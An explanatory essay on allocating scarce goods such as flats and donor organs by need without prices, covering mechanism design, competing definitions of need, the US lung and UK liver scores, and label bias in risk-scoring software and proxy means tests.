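# Need-Based Objectives for AI Systems That Allocate Without Prices: How to Specify and Protect Them

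## What it means to allocate by need, and three ways it goes wrong

Allocating by need means giving a scarce good to the people who need it most, rather than to those who will pay most for it. Transplant agencies do this with donor organs, housing authorities with public flats, aid agencies with food and cash, and welfare offices with benefits. Each has a need-based objective, meaning a stated goal of allocating by need, with need explicitly defined. Software increasingly assesses need, and the people who build it face a problem that economists call mechanism design without money. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for groups whose members have private information and pursue their own interests.

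### Why not use prices

One large merit of selling a good is that no official has to judge who needs it more. Someone desperate for a flat bids more than someone who would merely like one. But a bid reflects both how much the buyer needs the good and how much money the buyer has.

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), pulled the two apart in a small model. A person's demand at price p is

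x = A − Bλp + ε

where ε is that person's need relative to the average, λ is what an extra dollar is worth to them (more for the poor than for the rich), and A and B are constants. The ideal allocation is whatever each person would buy if all incomes were equal. Weitzman then measured how far two simple schemes fall from that ideal, in mean squared error. Equal rations for everyone miss by the variance of ε, because they ignore differences in need. A market at its clearing price p̂ misses by B²p̂² times the variance of λ, because it lets differences in income through. So the market does better where needs vary a lot and incomes vary little, and rationing does better in the reverse case. This is rationing of the crudest sort, in which nobody looks at anyone's need, and it still wins once incomes are unequal enough.

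Weitzman assumed that need and income are unrelated. For housing or food aid, this assumption makes the market look better than it is, since the neediest households often have the least to spend. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) covers the case where the people with the strongest social claim are willing to pay the least. Free public provision can then be the best policy, and this holds in more cases when a private market operates alongside it.

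Selling organs is also a crime in most places. In the United States Code, *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) sets a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both, for knowingly trading a human organ for transplantation. *Undue Incentives and repugnant transactions* (Roth, 2016) notes that nearly every country except Iran has a similar ban. Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel prize for his work on market design, calls such a sale a repugnant transaction. In *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, he defined the term as a deal that the participants want to make and other people think they shouldn't, even though it is hard to say what measurable harm the objectors suffer. These attitudes can change, but the historical record in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) suggests that the change can be quite slow. Anyone building a system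 to allocate organs has to take the ban as given.

### Who takes part, and what kind of system

The claimant is the person or household that wants the good. An intermediary, such as a hospital, caseworker or aid agency, often reports or acts for claimants, and its interests may differ from theirs or the public's. The operator is the body that runs the system and is accountable for it.

Operators usually give each claim a score before making a decision. The score is a number or category that sets the claimant's priority or entitlement, and it can be produced in several ways. With a points formula, staff add up fixed amounts, perhaps four points for overcrowding and three for an eviction notice. A rules-based algorithm applies written conditions in order, such as eligibility, then category, then date of application to break ties. A trained predictor is a statistical model fitted to past records,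 which estimates something such as the probability that a household will be homeless within a year. Nobody sets its weights by hand, so they depend on what those records contain. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, can read an applicant's letter or a caseworker's notes and propose a score, which can then depend on how the claim is worded as well as on the facts in it.

These systems differ greatly in how easily a claimant can work out what to say, but they share a more basic difficulty, which a small example illustrates.

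### The housing example

An operator has 20 identical flats and 100 households that want one. On average, 20 of the households have need 9, 30 have need 6 and 50 have need 2, and each household's need is independent of the others'. Giving a flat to a household with need 9 meets 9 points of need.

In a typical pool, an operator with perfect knowledge would house the 20 neediest households and meet 20 × 9 = 180 points of need. Economists call this the first-best allocation. Its average over all possible pools is nearer 175 points, because some pools contain fewer than 20 households with need 9. An operator who knows nothing can hold a lottery. The average household has need 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.6, so 20 flats allocated at random meet 92 points on average, about half the first-best total.

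A sale could meet more or less need than a lottery. If wealth decides who wins and is unrelated to need, the sale meets 92 units of need, the same as a lottery. If the 20 highest bidders each have a need of 2, it meets 40.

### Why unchecked claims are worth no more than a lottery

Suppose the operator asks each household to report its need, and a published rule turns the 100 reports into chances of getting a flat. The rule can take any form, such as serving the highest reports first or holding a weighted draw. The argument below assumes that every household wants a flat, that needs are independent, that the operator checks nothing, and that there is no penalty for a false report.

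1. Take one household and list the chance of a flat that each possible report would bring it, averaged over what the other 99 might report. Because needs are independent, its own need is no clue to anyone else's, so this list is the same whether its true need is 9, 6 or 2.
2. The household wants the highest chance on the list. As the list is the same at every level of need, so is the best report. If "9" brings the best odds, a household with need 2 will also report 9.
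3. The household's chance of a flat, call it c, therefore does not depend on its need. Two reports may tie for best, and needier households may happen to pick one of them more often, but both bring the same chance.
4. The need that the operator can expect to meet by way of this household is c times its average need, or 4.6c.
5. Add this up over all 100 households. Their chances sum to at most 20, because there are 20 flats. The total is at most 4.6 × 20 = 92 points, which is what the lottery meets.

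*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) starts from the same problem. When an official awards a single good based on unchecked reports between 0 and 1, "each agent would claim to have type 1".

A household with need 9 wants the flat more than a household with need 2. But it has nothing to give up in exchange for a better chance, so how much it wants the flat does not affect what it reports. Ben-Porath and colleagues show formally that, however much a claimant values the good, the condition for honest reporting reduces to a comparison of probabilities.

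A cleverer reply is that some rule might reward honesty indirectly. In *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions*, Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022) found such a rule for a particular kind of goal. Two groups each press for their own option, and the merits of the two options are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The decision-maker sides with the group that reports the stronger case, unless the two reports differ by more than one half, and then sides with the weaker. Each group has a one-half chance of winning whatever it reports, so neither gains by lying, and the decision-maker picks the better option 75% of the time instead of 50%.

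When that rule allocates one flat between two households, the needier household wins three times in four. Yet the rule meets no more need on average than a coin toss, because it gains a little in each of the many close cases and loses the same total in the few lopsided ones, where most is at stake. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that consulting the claimants gains nothing whenever the goal is a plain sum, so that one claimant's need counts the same whatever the other's is. An operator who counted correct picks instead of need met could easily believe it had found a way around this limit.

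### Prices, and what can stand in for them

Prices get around the obstacle by making a claim expensive. Suppose the households were equally rich, each would pay up to its need in some currency, and the operator sold the 20 flats at the highest losing bid. In the typical pool, a household with need 2 that bid 9 would be making the twenty-first bid of 9, which would push the price up to 9. It could then have to pay 9 for a flat worth 2 to it, so it is better off telling the truth. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) recalls that the general version of this scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, makes honest reporting each bidder's best choice and allocates the good to the bidders who value it most. Without payments, reports in a single allocation "carry virtually no information" beyond whether someone wants the good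 at all.

An operator that cannot charge needs a substitute for prices, and each substitute works by breaking one of the proof's assumptions. Checks and ordeals (burdens such as queuing, which people bear only if they want the good enough) make false claims less worthwhile. The operator can also use what people know about each other. *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2024) describes jury mechanisms, in which some people report on the others and cannot win anything themselves, so they have no stake in the answer.

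When the same claimants return repeatedly, the planner can use future allocations in place of money. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) explains that the planner can favour or penalise claimants in later rounds according to what they report now, or give each a budget of artificial currency. This suits food banks, which need deliveries all year, much better than it suits a family that may need a flat only once.

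Threatening to leave people with nothing is a weak substitute. Cavallo (2014), in *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money*, studied a scheme for allocating a scarce good and a plentiful but less valuable one, in which claimants who ask for the scarce good risk getting neither. If claimants' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, this scheme beats random allocation only when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few claimants value the scarce good far more than the rest do.

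### Strategy-proofness, preference and priority

A rule is strategy-proof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. This is attractive because claimants need no advice on how to play the system, and those who get advice gain no advantage. But the property is easy to overrate. Niemeyer and Preusser note that when every claimant simply wants the good, strategy-proofness means that a claimant's report can never change their own chance of getting it. A lottery meets this condition even though it takes no account of need.

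Much of the confusion comes from treating preference and priority as the same thing. A preference is what a claimant wants, such as the ground floor or the flat near the school. A priority is the claimant's place in the order of need. Suppose the flats differ, and households choose one after another in an order that the operator has fixed beforehand. No household has any reason to lie about which flat it likes, so the rule is strategy-proof with respect to preferences. But if the order depends on self-reported illness, households have a reason to exaggerate their illness. A vendor who describes a matching rule as strategy-proof is usually right that claimants can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but that claim doesn't cover misreporting the needs that determine their priority.

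*Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) shows that choices among different goods reveal need only in part, because they show how much a household values one good relative to another but not the absolute level, which the operator wants to know. For example, if one household values two flats at 9 and 6 and another values them at 3 and 2, the ratio is the same. Both households therefore rank every possible offer in the same way, and no rule without money can usefully tell them apart.

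A link between need and choosiness would partly solve this problem. Tokarski cites evidence that poorer applicants for affordable housing are less choosy, which would justify a faster waiting list for people who agree to take any suitable unit. The link can also run the other way, since a family that insists on one specialised school programme may have a child with an unusual need for it. An operator would have to know which pattern holds among its own claimants before relying on either.

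### Misreporting, proxy gaming and value drift

Misreporting is stating something false about one's need or preferences to get more. According to a 2005 US Government Accountability Office report cited in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026), applicants for public housing understated their income and hid assets to get under the eligibility threshold.

The usual defence is to rely less on what claimants say and more on facts that an operator can observe. Operators can seldom observe need itself, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for need, such as past spending or type of treatment. This allows proxy gaming, in which someone changes the measured facts themselves so that the score rises while need does not. Li and Qiu describe a similar problem in public procurement, where the score is meant to track a firm's capacity instead of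 need, and firms set up shell companies to create capacity that exists only on paper.

The two failures call for different remedies, and telling them apart takes care. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, did so on a national scale in Indonesia. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to the census of 25 million households that it used to target aid. Six months later, in a separate survey, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere, though the difference later faded. Television sales did not change, so people had underreported their televisions but had not given up buying them. That is reassuring about proxy gaming for this kind of asset, but going without a television is a large sacrifice to make for a form, and other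 proxies may be much easier to change.

Goodhart's law describes what happens to proxies in general. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart's original remark, made in 1975, was that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law. Proxy gaming is the adversarial mechanism. The regressional mechanism operates even when everyone is honest. If the score is an imperfect measure, the 20 households with the highest scores will on average be less needy than their scores suggest, because some of them scored highly partly by luck.

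The amount of damage depends on the errors in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If the score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, mistakes fill the very top of the ranking, and an operator with 20 flats chooses only from there. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a harmless case, in which the measure stops being informative at the top but the goal still reaches its maximum. A falling correlation between score and need is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove that the allocation has got worse.

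Value drift happens when the operator gradually replaces the stated objective with another, such as saving money or catching fraud. It can happen without anyone being dishonest. For example, the housing authority, under pressure over unpaid rent, might add a term for likely arrears to its score. Households with need 9 and old debts would then rank below households with need 6 and a steady wage. If 10 of the 20 flats went to the second group instead of the first, the need met would fall from 180 points to 150. Every claim on file would be true, and the authority would still describe its policy as housing those in greatest need.

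## Deciding what counts as need

The housing authority that added a term for likely arrears could still describe its policy as housing those in greatest need, because it had never written down what need meant. The word has several meanings, and the operator's choice of meaning affects who gets the flat. So the operator has to choose a definition precise enough to compute before anyone starts measuring.

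### Five definitions

The political theorist Jon Elster studied how institutions such as draft boards and transplant committees choose between people, and called the subject local justice. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) restates the part of his work most relevant to software. If a single number, w, can express how well someone is doing, an institution can favour whoever has the lowest w before receiving the good, whoever would have the highest w afterwards, or whoever's w would rise the most. Homelessness services in most of the United States favour the lowest w. Some elite schools favour the highest w afterwards, even if the school contributes little to it. Battlefield triage favours the largest rise in w, so medics pass over soldiers who will recover anyway and those beyond saving.

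Favouring whoever would have the highest w afterwards is hard to defend as a definition of need, since the household that would do best in a new flat may well be one that would have coped without it. It matters here because scores include it under the name "predicted outcome".

Let aᵢ be how well claimant i will fare over a stated period without the good, and bᵢ how well they will fare with it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let xᵢ be 1 if claimant i gets the good and 0 if not. Each definition that describes need then gives the operator a different quantity to maximise with the goods available.

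| Definition of need | What the operator maximises | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Σ xᵢ(1 − aᵢ) | Whoever will fare worst without the good |
| Benefit | Σ xᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ) | Whoever will gain most from it |
| Severity of deprivation | Σ xᵢ(m − cᵢ), where cᵢ is the claimant's condition today and m an acceptable minimum, counting only people below m | Whoever is furthest below the minimum now |
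| Time waited | Σ xᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is time on the list | Whoever has waited longest |
| Equal chances | The smallest pᵢ among equal claims, where pᵢ is a claimant's chance of the good | Nobody; the odds are the same |

Urgency and deprivation are easy to confuse. A family that has spent six years in one damp room is badly deprived but may be in a stable position, while the case of a family that will lose a comfortable flat on Friday is urgent even though they are not yet deprived. Time waited is attractive mainly because it requires no judgement about anyone's life, but it partly measures how early people learned that they could apply.

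Giving everyone an equal chance does not rank them, so this definition works only alongside another. The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When claims are equal and the good is indivisible, a lottery at least gives everyone an equal chance of it. Suppose that in one year only 15 households in the housing example have need 9. After they are housed, five flats are left for the 30 households with need 6, and a lottery gives each of those households a one-in-six chance. Applied to unequal claims, proportionality would also give a household with need 2 some chance of beating one with need 9, which few housing authorities would accept. Broome treats fairness as one consideration that others can outweigh.

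### Where urgency and benefit part

In the housing example, a household's need figure can be read as the number of months it would spend homeless over the next year without a flat. If a flat prevents all of those months, urgency and benefit give the same ranking. The rankings differ if the 20 households with need 9 are seriously ill and, without support, would still spend five months homeless after losing the tenancy. A flat then prevents four months of homelessness for each of them and six for each household with need 6. Ranking by urgency prevents 20 × 4 = 80 months of homelessness. Ranking by benefit prevents 20 × 6 = 120, but leaves all of the worst-off households without a flat.

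Neither answer is a mistake. Das notes that transplant systems commonly put sicker patients first, even where treating healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall, because people fear a system that could abandon them. The loss in overall benefit varies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. Allocating by expected gain produced 18–25% more total utility than treating patients above a risk threshold. Ferzana measured utility mainly by expected gain, which favored the first policy. Still, the predictions were equally accurate in both cases, so the difference came from how need was defined.

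Prioritarianism falls between the two, holding that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The operator maximises Σ xᵢ[g(bᵢ) − g(aᵢ)], where g rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. For example, g could be the square root. If one person's welfare would rise from 0.04 to 0.25 and another's from 0.49 to 0.81, the better-off person would gain more welfare (0.32 against 0.21), but the worse-off person would have priority because their gain is larger after taking square roots (0.3 against 0.2). The operator still has to choose how sharply g bends, which is an ethical judgement that data cannot settle.

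Tests of algorithmic fairness don't determine what counts as need either. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) describes the prominent tests as checking whether people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, get the same decisions with the same probability of error. A system could pass these tests under any definition of need in the table.

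### What a weight does

Many operators want urgency and benefit to count together, and combine them with a weight w between 0 and 1 (no longer Das's measure of welfare):

score = w × urgency + (1 − w) × benefit

Suppose patient A has urgency 1.0 and benefit 0.35, and patient B has urgency 0.3 and benefit 1.0. If urgency has weight w and benefit has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.35 + 0.65w and B scores 1 − 0.7w. A ranks first only when w exceeds about 0.48, so the organ goes to B at a weight of 0.45 and to A at 0.5. A committee might well treat those two weights as interchangeable.

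The threshold also depends on the scales. Suppose a benefit of 1.0 stands for ten extra years of life, and someone changes the scale so that 1.0 stands for twenty. A's benefit falls to 0.175 and B's to 0.5, though neither patient has changed. A now ranks first whenever w exceeds about 0.32. Giving urgency "40% of the weight" therefore has no definite effect unless the policy also defines a full mark on each scale.

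### What people choose when nobody sets the goal

If the operator doesn't define need, the staff who make the decisions will. Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Just Resource Allocation?* with 458 lay participants recruited online. Each participant repeatedly chose which of two homeless households should get transitional housing (a longer stay with support services) and which should go to an emergency shelter. The researchers had fitted a statistical model to records from St. Louis, Missouri, to predict how likely a household was to need homelessness services again within two years under each option.

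To find out each participant's leaning, the researchers showed them only these predictions, as low, medium or high risk. Of the 179 people who received no instructions about the goal, 67 were vulnerability-oriented, meaning they reliably chose the household at greater risk if it went to a shelter. Another 94 were outcome-oriented, meaning they reliably chose the household with the better prospects in transitional housing. The other 18 fitted neither description. An outcome-oriented choice is based on b in the notation above, rather than on benefit, b − a. The researchers could not cleanly test for benefit with only three risk levels.

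Seeing outcome predictions changed what people aimed for. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see predictions in an earlier task. Among participants with a clear leaning, 82 of the 126 who had seen predictions were outcome-oriented, compared with 12 of the 35 who had not. Kube and colleagues infer that roughly a third of people favour the vulnerable until they see outcome predictions, and then switch.

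Predictions also made the two groups choose differently. In a task with ten pairs of households, participants in both groups who read only descriptions picked the household with the better outlook about 40% of the time. When the descriptions came with predictions, vulnerability-oriented participants picked that household 27% of the time and outcome-oriented participants 68%.

These were members of the public, mostly white and male, and trained caseworkers may behave differently, though there is some sign that they share the same tendency. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which caseworkers with discretion sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from intensive help. Caseworkers' institutions also face conflicting goals, since US policy directs homelessness services to prioritise by risk, while evaluators often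 judge those services by how many households return within two years.

The two leanings lead to different decisions only 1.5% of the time when two households are drawn at random from the St. Louis records and risk is shown in three bands. When five households compete for one place and the screen shows exact probabilities, they disagree 63% of the time. An operator that buys a more precise predictor without stating its goal makes that goal affect many more decisions.

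### Setting weights by survey: the US lung score

Since March 2023 the United States has ranked patients waiting for a lung transplant by a composite score that adds up points for several attributes. At its launch, a patient could get up to 25 points for the risk of dying on the waiting list and up to 25 for expected survival after the transplant. Biological traits that make a match harder to find, such as blood type and height, could add up to 15. To improve access, patients under 18 got 20 points and people who had donated an organ got 5. The last 10 points were for how efficiently the lungs could reach the patient.

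Giving equal weight to urgency and to survival after transplant ranks patients by benefit, although it looks like a compromise between favoring the sickest patients and favoring those with the best prospects. In the notation above, urgency plus outcome is (1 − a) + b, which equals 1 + (b − a), and b − a is the benefit. This is only roughly true for lungs, because the score counts survival on the list over one year and survival after transplant over five.

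The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US allocation policy, drew on a public exercise to weigh these attributes. The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s that derives weights from paired comparisons. A participant sees two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and says which matters more if all else is equal. Suppose someone rates urgency as twice as important as outcome and four times as important as distance, and outcome as twice as important as distance. The weights are then 4/7 for urgency, 2/7 for outcome and 1/7 for distance. Real answers are usually slightly inconsistent, so the method calculates the weights that fit them best.

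The network is also developing this procedure for hearts, and Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) criticise it in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. Their main complaint is that participants have a stake in the answer. Staff at a small rural transplant centre gain if organs travel further, while staff at an urban centre gain if organs stay close. Patients and families have a reason to emphasise whatever would move them up the list. No way of counting the answers removes the problem entirely. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any voting rule that can select among three or more options will sometimes reward an insincere vote, unless it lets one person dictate the outcome.

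This shows that participants have a motive to bias their answers, but not how much they did so. Anagnostides and colleagues offer only one figure, and it is ambiguous. In a tentative survey about hearts, participants gave 13.9% of the weight to having been a living donor, which has nothing to do with medical urgency. That could reflect self-interest, gratitude, or a wish to encourage donation, which Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge might increase the supply of organs.

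Their other objections apply even if everyone is honest. Ten attributes make 45 pairs to compare, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Comparing attributes with "all else being equal" is often medically unrealistic, because the attributes are correlated. And a participant who sets a weight on blood type has to guess how it will affect a waiting list over several years, which a computer is better suited to estimate. Anagnostides and colleagues would rather ask people about goals, such as how to trade total years of life against the prospects of patients who are hard to match, and then calculate the weights that best achieve them. This seems right, although it requires a simulation of the waiting list that people have good reason to trust, and participants could still answer strategically.

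### A horizon that was too short: the UK liver score

An operator can choose a sensible definition and still write down the wrong formula. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, began ranking most adults on the liver list by a Transplant Benefit Score. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in earlier simulations, a benefit model led to fewer deaths on the list and more years of life than allocation by need, by outcome or by the existing regional system. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aim as more life-years from the available livers and fewer deaths among people waiting.

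Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind the score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between them in expected days of life over the next five years.

The cut-off can reverse the ranking of two patients. A 30-year-old who would live three years without a transplant and 25 with one gains 22 years. A 65-year-old who would live one year without a transplant and nine with one gains eight. Over a five-year horizon, both would survive the full five years after a transplant, so the younger patient's gain shrinks to 5 − 3 = 2 years and the older patient's to 5 − 1 = 4.

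A similar pattern appears in the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on standard measures than those aged 25 to 49, but their median benefit score was 1,317 days, against 706. Predicted survival after transplant was almost the same for both groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a possible 1,826. Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Because predicted survival after transplant was close to the maximum for everyone, a score meant to measure benefit largely measured urgency, and it relied heavily on age to predict that urgency. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant.

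Biases in the waiting-list data could also have distorted the predictions, so the horizon may not be the whole explanation. A longer horizon also does not simply put the young first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* reports a gain of 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 and over. These patients are a different population from the Edinburgh group, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support a twofold advantage for older patients.

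The scheme did well by its own measures. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not get worse. These results are partly why the error was hard to see, since a five-year measure does not count years of life lost after the fifth.

PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) recommended reviewing the weight the score gives to age, counting quality of life in deciding who gets a liver, and submitting the calculation to peer review. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties.

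Changes have come slowly. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022 and set the effect of being in hospital to zero in May 2023. Its technical work on new estimates kept the five-year follow-up. A full review followed and, according to PSC Support's September 2025 response to the draft, recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, that a needs-based score include quality of life, and that patients be able to appeal. These recommendations go well beyond lengthening the follow-up and reopen the definition of need. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that the field has yet to agree even on whether benefit should count in liver allocation. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow.

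### What the written objective must fix

A written objective has to start with a unit. "Months of homelessness prevented" is usable, but the housing authority must also say whether it counts households or people, because a family of five counts once if it counts households and five times if it counts people. Borrowing a unit from an existing form is risky. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* that the survey Los Angeles long used to rank homeless people was never designed to match people to housing.

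The time horizon should run for as long as the good makes a difference. If the data stop earlier, the operator can estimate the rest, publish the uncertainty, and check how the ranking changes under several horizons. That check would have exposed the liver problem before launch. The document should include the weights, their scales, and a pair of worked cases like patients A and B, so that a reader can see which trade-off the operator has accepted.

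Hard limits are conditions that no score can outweigh. In the UK, super-urgent liver patients, who will not live long without a transplant, come before anyone ranked by benefit. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* adds that waiting time sets the order among them, so it is the tie-break. Tie-breaks deserve more thought than they usually get, because with need levels as coarse as 9, 6 and 2, an operator will often have more tied households than flats, and the tie-break will decide who gets the last ones.

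The document must also say who may amend it. The British Liver Trust explains that recommendations from the review of the liver scheme go to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior management. The document should also set a deadline for making agreed changes. PSC Support complains that adjustments already agreed had gone unimplemented for more than five years. Analysts can re-estimate a survival curve or a risk of homelessness under routine supervision as new data arrive. But adding a term for likely arrears changes what the housing authority is trying to achieve, so it should require the same kind of public decision that adopted the objective.

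## Choosing data that stand in for need

An operator that defines need as months of homelessness prevented still has to find a proxy for it. When a model produces the score, the most important decision is which recorded outcome to train it to predict.

### How the label sets the goal

A developer trains a model on past cases. Each case has inputs, which are facts known at the time of the decision, such as age, diagnoses or earlier evictions, and a label, which is an outcome recorded later. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close to the labels as possible. For a new claimant with inputs X, the model's score is roughly E[Y | X], the average label Y among past claimants with the same inputs. An operator that serves the highest scores first is therefore prioritizing claimants with a high predicted Y, however its written policy defines need.

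Random differences between the label Y and need largely cancel out over many cases, but systematic ones don't. Suppose Y = aN, where N is need and a is the fraction of it that reaches the records. A household with need 9 whose members rarely see a doctor or caseworker might have a = 0.5, and so a label of 4.5. A household with need 6 and a = 1 has a label of 6 and goes first. Predicting Y more accurately doesn't help, since even a perfect prediction puts the two households in the wrong order. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term label bias for this kind of systematic gap between the label and the outcome that matters.

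In the housing example, suppose an operator using a proxy gives flats to 12 of the 20 neediest households and to 8 households with need 6. The allocation meets 12 × 9 + 8 × 6 = 156 points of need, against 180 with perfect knowledge and 92 with a lottery. The exclusion error, the share of qualifying households that the operator misses, is 8 in 20, or 40%. The inclusion error, the share of flats that go to households outside the neediest 20, is also 40%, because there are as many flats as qualifying households and every household missed frees a flat for someone else. If those 8 flats went to households with need 2, the need met would fall to 124 points, but both errors would stay at 40%, because error rates count mistakes without measuring how bad they are.

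### Health costs as a stand-in for health need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used tools. They had its inputs, predictions and label, which outsiders seldom see, along with patients' later medical records.

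The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average,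 and care for White patients $34,059.

The bias arose because spending reflected illness differently for Black and White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though all the patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely causes such as transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

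To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap was, but not what better software would achieve, because the swaps used health data from the year the software was trying to predict.

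The researchers also trained three new predictors that differed only in their label. The table describes the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

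The three differ by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness they capture, and a developer could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study was published, they still hoped to build the improvement into a future version.

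A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, a 2024 paper, illustrates the problem using diabetes. With diagnosis as the label, ordinary models underestimated people's risk, and adding insurance status as an input made the predictions worse. This makes sense if uninsured people are diagnosed less often, because a model will then learn to associate being uninsured with being healthy. A model that explicitly accounted for poor access to care did better, but its builders needed prior knowledge to set it up.

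Adding data can also do harm in the hospital case. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 available inputs. The other left out past spending and demographic details and used only the 128 inputs on current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model enrolled more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients. Their rule is to drop an input if, among otherwise similar people, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with real need in the other.

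Applying that rule takes some knowledge of real need, so they suggest measuring it for a subset of people when measuring everyone's would be too expensive. The subset may not have to be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased label in the same hospital case using 1,024 patients, 3% of the data.

### Proxy means tests

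In poorer countries, many people farm or work informally, and the government has no record of what they earn. A proxy means test estimates a household's income or consumption from things a visitor can check. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests to target social programmes.

Surveyors spend hours with each of a few thousand households, recording what they consume. An analyst then fits weights that predict a household's consumption from features such as its roof, the number of rooms, the number of children and whether it has a fridge. Enumerators briefly visit every household that might qualify, and the programme serves those with the lowest predicted consumption. The label, consumption, is much closer to need than the hospital's label was, at least if need means severity of deprivation. The main weakness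 is the prediction, because a family can lose its income in a week without any change to its roof or the number of rooms.

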